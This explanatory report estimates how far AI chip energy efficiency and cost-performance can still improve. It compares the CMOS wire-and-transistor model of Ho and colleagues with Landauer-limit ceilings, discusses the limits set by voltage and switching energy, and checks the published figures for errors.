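# Estimates of how much further AI hardware can improve in performance, energy efficiency and price

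## What headroom means and how it is measured

AI models run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, and each generation has delivered more computation per unit of electricity and per dollar than the one before. Several groups have estimated how much further this improvement can go before it meets a physical or economic limit. Their estimates range from almost no further improvement to a factor of about a million, partly because they measure different things.

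### Operations, joules and dollars

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers held in a form much like scientific notation. Neural networks consist largely of such arithmetic, so the number of FLOP is a fair measure of how much work a chip has done. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and FLOP/J, the number per joule, measures energy efficiency. FLOP/s per watt is the same quantity as FLOP/J, because one watt is one joule per second.

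Most estimates start from the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, take its speed as about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its power draw as 700 watts:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 700 J/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J

Each operation therefore uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule. Both inputs are nominal ratings. A working data centre gets fewer operations per joule, because real workloads run below the peak speed and the 700 watts excludes cooling, networking and everything else in the building.

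FLOP per dollar divides the operations that a piece of hardware performs over its life by what it costs to own. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023 and its useful life at about five years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for those five years costs roughly $3,000. Running at full speed throughout, the chip would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. Electricity is a small part of the cost today, but it would matter far more if chips became very cheap and electricity did not, because FLOP/J would then limit how many operations a dollar could buy.

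All these figures depend on precision, the number of bits in each number that the chip computes with. The H100 figure above is for 16-bit numbers (FP16); FP8 and FP4 use eight bits and four. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes in its hardware database that formats with more bits are more exact but need more storage and computation. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision roughly doubles the speed of existing chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. For ideal hardware, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, because binary long multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes about n² small steps. On that assumption, a 4-bit operation uses one sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one.

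Headroom is the ratio of a ceiling, the highest value an estimate allows for a stated technology, to a baseline, the value for a particular present-day chip at a particular precision. Because the ratios are large, people usually give them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Ho and colleagues estimate a central ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. They divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J at 16 bits, compare this with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹², and find headroom of about 207 times, or 2.3 OOMs. Comparing the 4-bit ceiling directly with the 16-bit baseline would have given a factor of about 3,400, or 3.5 OOMs, under the same physical assumptions.

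The choice of baseline can change the estimate almost as much. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note whose estimate is at the top of the published range, puts present efficiency at about 10¹³ FLOP/J and finds about 6.5 OOMs of headroom. The same ceiling would be 7.3 OOMs above the H100's 16-bit efficiency. Any gain in efficiency since 2022 has already used up part of the headroom in estimates that start from the H100.

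### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, in which transistors work as electrical switches and the presence or absence of charge represents a bit. A wire at the supply voltage might represent 1, and a wire at zero volts 0. To change the bit, the circuit has to add charge to the wire and the transistors connected to it, or drain charge from them.

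Wires and transistors both store charge as a capacitor does. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws an energy of CV² from the power supply. Half turns to heat during charging. The other half, ½CV², is stored until the circuit drains the charge to ground, when it also becomes heat. Ho and colleagues therefore use CV² for the energy that wires consume, rather than ½CV², the formula for stored energy.

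Voltage has the largest effect in the expression, since halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. Capacitance is harder to reduce. A wire's capacitance grows with its length, and Ho and colleagues found that industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 consistently put it at around 2 picofarads per centimetre. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but the total length of wire on a chip has kept growing. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed roughly half of all switching energy to wires, and they think wires now probably account for most of it.

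They also collected rough energy costs for events inside and around a modern processor. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Event | Approximate energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Reading or writing one bit in external memory (DRAM) | 5,000 fJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |

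The values vary with the hardware and the task. At its rated speed and power, the H100 uses about 700 fJ per operation, so the arithmetic itself would account for only about a fifth of the energy. Control circuits, data movement and other overheads presumably use the rest.

A chip also loses energy when nothing is switching, because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. Ho and colleagues give an example using a leakage of 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a value reported for older designs. At 0.65 volts, 80 billion such transistors (the number in an H100) would waste 520 watts. FinFETs, the transistors that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s, leak far less, and the same calculation for them gives about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage still matters because it limits how far designers can lower the voltage. At very low voltages, the difference between "on" and "off" becomes small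 and circuits slow down, so current leaks for longer during each operation.

### The Landauer limit

Even without these engineering overheads, thermodynamics would set a minimum on energy use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Resetting a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. At temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. The H100 uses some 250 million times as much for each 16-bit operation. Because the limit applies to bits erased, converting it to a ceiling in FLOP/J requires deciding how many bits an operation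 erases. Forethought assumes about ten for 8-bit arithmetic, because two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which loses eight bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. A machine that never erased anything would escape the limit. This is the idea behind reversible computing, in which the inputs of every step remain recoverable from its outputs.

### Bounds, projections and targets

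Estimates of how much better chips can get differ in kind. A physical bound is a value that no machine of a given type can exceed. Forethought's Landauer figure is such a bound for any computer that erases bits, although its ten bits per operation is a rough guess. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculate is narrower, applying only to digital CMOS chips that keep memory separate from logic and lose their stored energy as heat at each switch. It also relies heavily on judgement about what is practical, so they present a probability distribution, with a 50% chance that progress stops before a further 207-fold gain and a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. Neither calculation estimates when chips might reach the limit or implies that anyone will build one that does.

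An engineering projection forecasts what industry will probably manufacture, and when. The standard example is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published by the engineering society IEEE, whose 2022 edition forecasts chip efficiency up to 2037. The gap between a projection and a bound can be wide even for a single dimension. Ho and colleagues report that the roadmap projects the spacing between transistor gates to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, whereas their own range for the minimum size of a transistor goes down to 2.5 nanometres. Some work mixes the two approaches. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* extends historical trends in chip features but forecasts that miniaturisation will stop at or before 0.7 nanometres. Projections can also be wrong. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would overtake switching as the main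 use of power by the end of that decade, but a 2014 study put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy.

Targets are different again, because they express what somebody would like to happen. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by researchers from universities and technology companies, defines success as a 1,000-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training and inference within ten years. The roadmap does not derive this number as a limit. It counts on leaner AI models as well as better hardware and aims to maximise "intelligence per joule", so the 1,000 is not a figure for FLOP/J and does not contradict a hardware ceiling of 207. If chips kept improving by 40% a year, they would contribute a factor of about 29 over the decade, and other changes would have to supply the remaining factor of 35.

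### The measured trend

Koomey's law describes the growth in computing's energy efficiency. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. They report a similar doubling time of about 2.7 years for GPUs working with 32-bit numbers.

For AI chips, the commonly used figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (October 2024), which put the doubling time at two years. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year but pairs it with a doubling time of 2.7 years. These two figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years, while doubling every 2.7 years means growth of only 29% a year. The longer doubling time may be carried over from the older GPU series, though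 Epoch AI does not explain it.

Other evidence gives both lower and higher figures. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year. A rough check using whole data centres gives a higher figure. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and according to its *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Dividing one annual growth rate by the other gives about 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year, although each record is based on a handful of sites and barely two years of data. An improvement of 30% to 40% a year seems a fair estimate.

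Statistics on energy per task show much faster improvement. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, describes a very large fall in the energy used per AI query. That measure can also improve when developers write better software or use a smaller model to answer a query, so it is a poor guide to FLOP/J, and a ceiling on chip efficiency does not limit it in the same way.

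### Why forecasters care about the ceiling

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI attributes the growth to developers running more chips in parallel, training for longer, and using better chips. Much of the growth comes from higher spending, with the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply the cost of a training run by more than 270,000, which no company or government could pay for.

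Electricity supply sets a similar limit. The computation that AI can perform in a year equals FLOP/J multiplied by the joules available. Fivefold growth is 0.7 OOMs a year, of which a 40% gain in energy efficiency supplies only about 0.15. Nearly all the rest has to come from using more energy. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have risen at broadly similar rates (the latter by about 49% a year since 2023, Epoch AI estimates). A dollar of AI chips therefore draws about as much power as it used to, as Epoch AI points out. Total power consumption thus rises with spending, and better chips have not eased the pressure on supply.

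AI budgets and power supplies will eventually stop growing several times faster than the economy. Growth in AI computation would then depend much more on improvements in the chips, and the headroom would determine how long those improvements could continue. At 40% a year, the 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues allow would last about 16 years from the H100's release, until 2038. At 29% a year, it would last until 2043. Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would take 44 years even at the faster rate.

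## The ceiling set by transistors and wires in today's chip technology

Ho and colleagues estimate their ceiling by adding two minimums: the least energy a chip could use to switch transistors during one operation, and the least it could use to charge the wires between them. They assume the operation uses 4-bit numbers. Researchers have proposed ways to train neural networks with numbers that short, so 4-bit arithmetic gives the highest ceiling that is still relevant to AI.

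The model consists of two products:

transistor energy = energy per switch × switches per operation

wire energy = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

The ceiling in FLOP/J is one divided by the sum of these two energies. Ho and colleagues leave out the energy of storing bits, which is tiny, and the brief short circuit when a gate switches, which they think would raise the total by less than half. They also leave out leakage, and whether that is reasonable depends on the voltage.

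They give each parameter a range. The table adds the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the range's two ends.

| Parameter | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
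| Wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

### Where the ranges come from

Ho and colleagues start their estimate of the energy of a switch from about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. They call this the Landauer limit, but it is the thermal energy kT, and the Landauer limit is kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The difference hardly matters here, because thermal noise would swamp a signal that small, and they estimate that reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Earlier papers had put the minimum between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Ho and colleagues raise the upper end to 10⁻¹⁸.

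The estimate of the number of switches starts from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers, using 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. The estimate counts these as 368 transistors and rounds down to 300, because designers can usually save some transistors by treating a circuit as a whole. Only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any one clock cycle, according to *Energy efficiency limits of digital circuits based on CMOS transistors* (Alon, Liu and Kuhn, 2015), so the lower end of the range is 30. The upper end of 3,000 assumes little saving from idle transistors and ten times as many transistors, to allow for control circuits and other overheads.

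The tenfold overhead roughly matches an estimate for the H100. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation completed per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 49,000 transistors per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

Each switching transistor has to charge at least one wire, so the number of wires has the same range as the number of switching transistors. The upper end for wire capacitance is today's value, 2 picofarads per centimetre. Better insulation could cut this by a factor of about four at most, because silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1. Thinner wires or wider spacing would also reduce capacitance. But thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly, while wider spacing makes the chip larger, so signals have further to travel,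 and even light travels only 16 centimetres during one H100 clock cycle. Ho and colleagues still set the lower end at a tenth of today's value, which they describe as optimistic.

A wire capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre is optimistic. *Solid-state transcapacitor* (Mathuriya, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the energy per metre of wire as πε₀V²/ln(d/a), where V is the voltage and ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space. In the textbook case of two parallel wires, d is their separation and a is their radius. By this formula, the wires would have to sit about four radii apart, with no solid insulator between them, to reach that capacitance.

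Wire length depends on how small transistors can become. A transistor's gate is the electrode that turns it on and off. Published estimates of the gate's minimum width range from 0.5 nanometres (the repeating unit of a silicon crystal) to about 3. A whole transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, so Ho and colleagues take 2.5 nanometres as the smallest possible transistor width. Their pessimistic estimate uses the industry roadmap's gate spacing of 38 nanometres for 2037.

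To convert these sizes into wire lengths, the paper uses the H100 again. If wires used all of its 700 watts and a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle, each transistor would have about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the present gate spacing of 48 nanometres. Multiplying 2.5 and 38 by five gives the range of 12.5 to 190 nanometres. The paper prints 8 × 10¹¹ for the number of transistors in this step, but the H100 has 8 × 10¹⁰, and only the smaller number produces the stated result. The calculation also assumes a supply of 1 volt. At about 0.7 volts, the value Ho and colleagues give for current chips, the inferred length would double. If wires use only half the chip's power, the length would halve, so the two simplifications roughly cancel.

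### From the ranges to 207 times the H100

At the midpoints, the transistors cost 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J × 300, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. If they were the only cost, a chip could perform 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. The wires cost

6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ m × 300 × (0.245 V)² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

which alone would allow 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. The two together come to 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and the ceiling is therefore about 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. After adjustment for precision, this is about 400 times the efficiency of the H100.

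Nearly all of that gain would have to come from reducing the energy per switch. With a tenth of its transistors active, the H100 makes about 14,600 switches per 16-bit operation, equivalent to about 900 per 4-bit operation. Each switch uses an average of 48 attojoules (aJ, 10⁻¹⁸ joules), including the energy used by wires and everything else the chip does. The midpoints imply 300 switches per 4-bit operation at 0.36 aJ each. Fewer switches would therefore contribute a factor of 3 to the gain, and lower energy per switch a factor of more than 130.

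Rather than using the midpoints, Ho and colleagues draw a random value for each parameter, treating equal ratios within its range as equally likely. They then calculate the ceiling and repeat the process many times. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, about half the midpoint figure. Much of the difference arises because the energy used by the transistors is added to the energy used by the wires. Suppose that one draw makes the transistors use ten times as much energy as their midpoint and the wires a tenth as much. The two changes would cancel if the energies were multiplied, but because they are added, the total is five times as high. A rough calculation suggests that this effect alone would lower the mean to between 5 and 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

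The rest of the reduction probably comes from correlations between capacitance, wire length and voltage. Ho and colleagues suspected that these parameters depend on one another but did not know how, so their simulation picks the strength of the correlation at random, with positive and negative equally likely. They acknowledge that this method is ad hoc, but argue that treating the parameters as independent would make the result look too certain. The method widens the distribution for wires.

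The final distribution has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The range within one standard deviation of 207 is 41 to about 1,000, close to the quoted range of 50 to 1,000. The range within two standard deviations is about 8 to 5,200.

The paper's parameter table also lists the extremes for each part of the model, and those for wires are wrong. The table gives 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but its own inputs produce 2.4 × 10¹³ with every parameter at its worst and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ with every parameter at its best. The calculation presumably multiplied by the voltage instead of its square, since doing so reproduces the printed numbers. The simulation does not seem to contain this mistake. Its reported mean is 4.7 × 10¹⁵, whereas without the square the midpoints would give a combined ceiling of only 3.6 × 10¹⁵, and random sampling can only lower the mean from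 there.

The next table shows how much the ceiling changes when each parameter goes from its worst value to its best while the others stay at their midpoints.

| Parameter | Ceiling at worst value (FLOP/J) | Ceiling at best value (FLOP/J) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and wires per operation | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| Supply voltage | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 6.3 |
| Energy per switch | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 |
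| Wire length | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4.0 |
| Wire capacitance | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 |

The number of switches matters most by far, because it multiplies both parts of the energy use. It depends partly on the chip's design. A chip that only multiplied 4-bit numbers would approach the lower end of the range, but would be useful for very little else. The other parameters have smaller effects because each influences only one part of the energy use. This ranking holds only if the ranges are right, and there are reasons to doubt those for voltage and energy per switch.

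### How low the voltage can go

For several decades, chipmakers lowered the supply voltage in proportion to transistor size. Alon and colleagues explain why this stopped in the early 2000s. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage reaches a threshold, and the threshold must fall along with the supply voltage to keep the circuit fast. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How fast it grows depends on the thermal voltage (kT divided by the charge of an electron), which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature regardless of transistor size.

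At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs a 60-millivolt change in gate voltage to change its current tenfold. From this, Swanson and Meindl calculated in 1972 that CMOS logic could in theory work at 36 millivolts. (Ho and colleagues' paper omits a logarithm from the formula for this minimum, which as printed would give 104 millivolts.) At 36 millivolts, a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues reject the figure as unrealistic because they think the error correction needed to make complex circuits work at that voltage would cancel the energy savings.

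A circuit uses the least energy at a voltage above the lowest at which it works, because below that point the extra leakage from running slower outweighs the savings in switching. Ho and colleagues cite *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling* (Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues, 2004) and a follow-up study that found the minimum at around 0.2 volts for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. They also cite a 2022 estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current. The lower end of Ho and colleagues' own range, 0.1 volts, is below both figures. Mathuriya and colleagues, who propose a replacement for the transistor, put the range for CMOS at 0.25 to 1 volt.

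Lowering the voltage of an experimental Nvidia chip saves energy but slows the chip down. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) reports 95.6 trillion operations per joule at 0.46 volts on a benchmark neural-network layer, and 38.7 trillion at the normal 0.67 volts on a complete language model. The workloads differ, but the ratio of 2.5 is not far from the 2.1 expected if energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage. The chip runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts and at 152 to 1,760 megahertz, according to eeNews Europe's *AI inference engine on 5nm hits 95TOPS/W*. If the lowest voltage goes with the lowest frequency, as one would expect, the chip is nearly twelve times slower at its most efficient setting than at its fastest.

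AI can tolerate slow circuits better than most software because developers can spread the work over more of them. *Practical Strategies for Power-Efficient Computing Technologies* reports that running parallel programs at intermediate voltages can improve power efficiency about eightfold with no loss of overall performance, although the same work then needs more chips. The savings also become harder to obtain as chips run hotter. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, calculate that conventional logic at about 0.245 volts would use roughly a sixth of the energy projected for the end of the industry roadmap. However, their calculation is for a chip that uses 0.01 watts, while an H100 uses 700 watts.

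Leakage makes it hard to combine low voltage with high speed. At ceiling efficiency, a chip as fast as the H100 would need only 3.4 watts for 16-bit arithmetic. Based on the FinFET leakage that Ho and colleagues report, 80 billion transistors with normal thresholds would leak about 3 milliwatts at 0.2 volts, which supports their decision to ignore leakage. But lowering the threshold to keep the chip fast would increase leakage, by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts in an ideal transistor. A reduction of 0.18 volts would make leakage about as large as the switching power, and a reduction of 0.3 volts would bring it to 320 watts. Leakage rises less steeply in real transistors, so reaching these levels would take a larger reduction. Ho and colleagues say that their conclusion holds only while voltages stay sufficiently high, and they list a proper treatment of leakage at low voltage among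 the improvements their model needs.

In the model, though, a higher minimum voltage lowers the ceiling only moderately. With a range of 0.25 to 0.6 volts, the ceiling at the midpoints falls from 9.3 × 10¹⁵ to 5.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. With a range of 0.5 to 0.6 volts, it falls to 3.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, still about 130 times the H100's efficiency. The drop is limited because the model uses voltage only in its wire formula and sets the energy of a transistor switch independently.

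### How little energy a switch can use

In a real circuit, energy and voltage are connected, because the energy that a signal takes from the power supply is its charge multiplied by the voltage. At 0.245 volts, a switch that used 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules would move only four or five electrons. At the lowest energy in the range and the highest voltage, it would move a third of an electron, which is impossible, but the published description of the sampling does not exclude that combination. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) simulates one of the most advanced current transistors and finds a switching energy of 30 to 50 attojoules (3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules). With the gate capacitance reported in the paper and a supply of 0.7 volts, each switch would move about 280 electrons.

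Michael Frank, a computer engineer who later worked at Sandia National Laboratories, had already set out the idea that reliability sets the minimum energy in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005). Thermal fluctuations put a signal in the wrong state with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy difference between the right state and the wrong one. An energy of 1 electronvolt, or 0.16 aJ, gives an error probability of about 10⁻¹⁷, and Frank did not expect practical systems to go far below that energy. Ho and colleagues use almost the same value as their midpoint. At the bottom of their range, the formula gives one error in every 1,400 switches, so an operation with only 30 switches would go wrong about 2% of the time.

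Frank set a stricter condition, which the later model leaves out. A signal consists of many electrons, and in his view each needs a barrier of about 1 electronvolt to stop it leaking away. The smallest logic circuits of 2005 used about 10,000 electrons per signal. He estimated that this limited chips of that generation to about 10¹⁰ double-precision (64-bit) operations per joule, even if they did nothing but arithmetic. He doubted that ordinary transistors could work with many fewer than 100 electrons, which left room for about a 100-fold improvement, up to 10¹² operations per joule. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues corresponds to about 1.8 × 10¹³, or 18 times as many. Real machines have not yet reached either figure. By Frank and Edwards' numbers, the supercomputer Frontier managed 5.2 × 10¹⁰ in 2022.

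The following table shows how the ceiling changes when the model uses other published values for the energy per switch and keeps everything else at its midpoint. The 5 aJ figure is a rough limit due to leakage, from Frank's slides *The Reversible Computing Question* (2006).

| Energy per switch | Basis | Ceiling (FLOP/J, 4-bit) | Gain over H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 aJ | Midpoint of Ho and colleagues | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 407 |
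| 0.4 aJ | Reliability limit in Mamaluy and colleagues | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 249 |
| 5 aJ | Frank's leakage limit | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 28 |
| 16 aJ | Frank's 100 electrons at 1 electronvolt each | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 9 |
| 30–50 aJ | Current transistor in Mamaluy and colleagues | 0.7–1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3–5 |

If the minimum energy applies to each electron rather than to the whole signal, most of the room for improvement disappears. Frank's requirement of 1 electronvolt per electron is probably too strict, since circuits work at 0.2 volts, where each electron carries only a fifth of that energy. But even 100 electrons at 0.245 volts would use 3.9 aJ, several times the highest value that Ho and colleagues consider. To reach their central ceiling, transistors would have to switch reliably with only a few electrons, which conventional designs may never do.

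Less reliable logic could partly get around these limits. In *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory*, Agarwal, Cook and colleagues (2016) expected miniaturisation to end with circuits that sometimes give wrong answers. Smaller signals save energy but cause more errors, which take energy to correct, so total energy use is lowest at an intermediate signal size. Agarwal and colleagues found correction methods that roughly halve the minimum energy. Frank had argued in 2005 that error correction could save no energy, but he co-authored the 2016 paper and so seems to have softened that view slightly. Neural networks might not need every error corrected. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that error-tolerant workloads can operate below their limit of 0.4 aJ, but do not calculate how far.

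Frank and Edwards reach the most pessimistic conclusion about conventional chips. They consider the energy of a complete logic node, meaning a gate's output together with the wires and other gates it drives. According to them, wires, fan-out (the number of gates each output drives) and other overheads multiply the energy of the bare transistor channels by 30 to 40. On the industry roadmap, the energy of a node levels off at around 200 aJ by about 2030, only a factor of two below the 2022 level. They think another factor of four might remain before thermal noise becomes a problem, for a total factor of eight from 2022. That would leave about 50 aJ per node. Even if six transistors share it, each accounts for about 8 aJ, more than 20 times the midpoint energy of a transistor and its wire in Ho and colleagues' model.

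The eightfold limit applies to the low-level circuits, and better chip designs could add further gains by using fewer switches per operation. Even so, it is about two standard deviations below the central estimate of 207. Frank has also given this warning too early before. His slides *Reversible Computing* (2004) suggested that conventional CMOS might be only a factor of ten from its practical limit. In 2023, he and Edwards again put the limit about a factor of ten away, although by their own figures the minimum energy of a gate had fallen 200-fold between 1997 and 2022.

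### Wires outside the arithmetic unit

Transistors account for only half of the energy at the midpoints. The treatment of wires is also optimistic, because Ho and colleagues mainly consider wires within the arithmetic unit and assume these are representative of the rest. In a real chip, numbers also travel much longer distances between the arithmetic units and on-chip memory.

Sending one bit across a chip currently takes about 600 femtojoules. Lowering the voltage and capacitance to their midpoints would reduce this to roughly 23 femtojoules, but a 4-bit operation at the midpoints uses only 0.11 femtojoules. Sending just one bit across the full width of the chip for every 200 operations or so would therefore double the energy per operation. Designers avoid much of this traffic by reusing each number many times once it has arrived, but the arithmetic would have to be extremely local for the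 traffic to become negligible.

The calibration against the H100 partly offsets this omission, because it attributes the whole chip's power to wires, including long ones. But the model then shrinks all those wires in proportion to the transistors. This is reasonable for wires between neighbouring gates. A wire that crosses the chip, however, gets shorter only if the chip gets smaller, and chipmakers have generally used smaller transistors to fit more of them into the same area. The calculation also excludes external memory, which uses even more energy per bit.

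### Measured chips and later uses of the estimate

The Nvidia test chip provides a baseline at the same precision as the model. The central ceiling is 49 times the chip's best result, 9.6 × 10¹³ operations per joule, and 121 times its result at normal voltage. The chip measures 0.15 square millimetres and was made only to run neural networks, so these results overstate the efficiency a full GPU would reach with the same technology. Even so, low voltage and a specialised design had achieved part of the 207-fold gain by early 2023, at least in the laboratory.

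Mamaluy and colleagues provide an independent check on the number of switches. They say that multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the product to a running total takes thousands of switching events and 0.1 to 5 picojoules in the logic alone. Under the square rule, the midpoint of 300 switches per operation at 4 bits becomes 1,200 at 8 bits. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so it would take 2,400 switches, which is compatible with their figure. They also agree that devices and wires each account for up to about half of the energy. They differ on the prospects for digital chips, arguing that improving the digital switch alone cannot deliver the hundredfold or greater savings they want for AI, because each operation needs so many switches.

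Ho and colleagues call their work a first pass, but later authors have tended to use the result rather than revise it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J as its central value for the efficiency limit, with a range of two standard deviations either way. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues, alongside a 2019 paper, for a floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation. Ho and colleagues' central result is much lower, at 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. A floor of 100 femtojoules is close to the energy 16-bit arithmetic already uses, and Nvidia's test chip used about 10 femtojoules for each 4-bit operation.

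## Ceilings for chips that go beyond today's technology

The CMOS ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J applies only to chips built much like today's. Ho and colleagues exclude analog circuits, optical connections, devices that store bits in electron spin, carbon-nanotube wires, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover a signal's energy after using it. Some published estimates for such hardware are far higher, but they tend to rest on a few lines of arithmetic.

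### The ceiling from the Landauer limit

Forethought's ceiling involves no model of a device at all. At the Landauer limit, one joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures. With ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, the ceiling is

3 × 10²⁰ erasures/J ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J

or 6.5 OOMs above the assumed present-day efficiency of 10¹³ FLOP/J.

A separate calculation gives a similar result. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a blog post by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at less than 0.32 electronvolts, assuming the computer erases all 16 input bits. That allows about 2 × 10¹⁹ multiplications per joule.

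Forethought's baseline of 10¹³ FLOP/J is too high for an H100, though Forethought does not say what precision it assumes. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* lists 5.65 × 10¹² for the H100, but this includes a further doubling that applies only when the chip can skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's newer B200 comes closer to the baseline. It performs about three times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the A100, which performs 312 trillion per second at 400 watts, or 7.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J. If each halving of precision doubles the rate, the B200 reaches about 4.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits and 9.4 × 10¹² at 4 bits.

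The baseline therefore matches 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip, whereas the ceiling is for 8-bit arithmetic. If both were for 8-bit arithmetic, the headroom would be 6.8 orders of magnitude above the B200 and 7.0 above the H100. The mismatch makes the published figure of 6.5 slightly too low, though the error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Why the two ceilings are so far apart

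Forethought's ceiling is about 6,400 times the CMOS ceiling, a gap of 3.8 OOMs. The precisions differ here too, because the CMOS figure is for 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit operation would erase about five bits, counting as Forethought does, which raises the Landauer-based ceiling to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J and the gap to 4.1 OOMs. The table breaks this gap down by cause, using the midpoints of the CMOS model.

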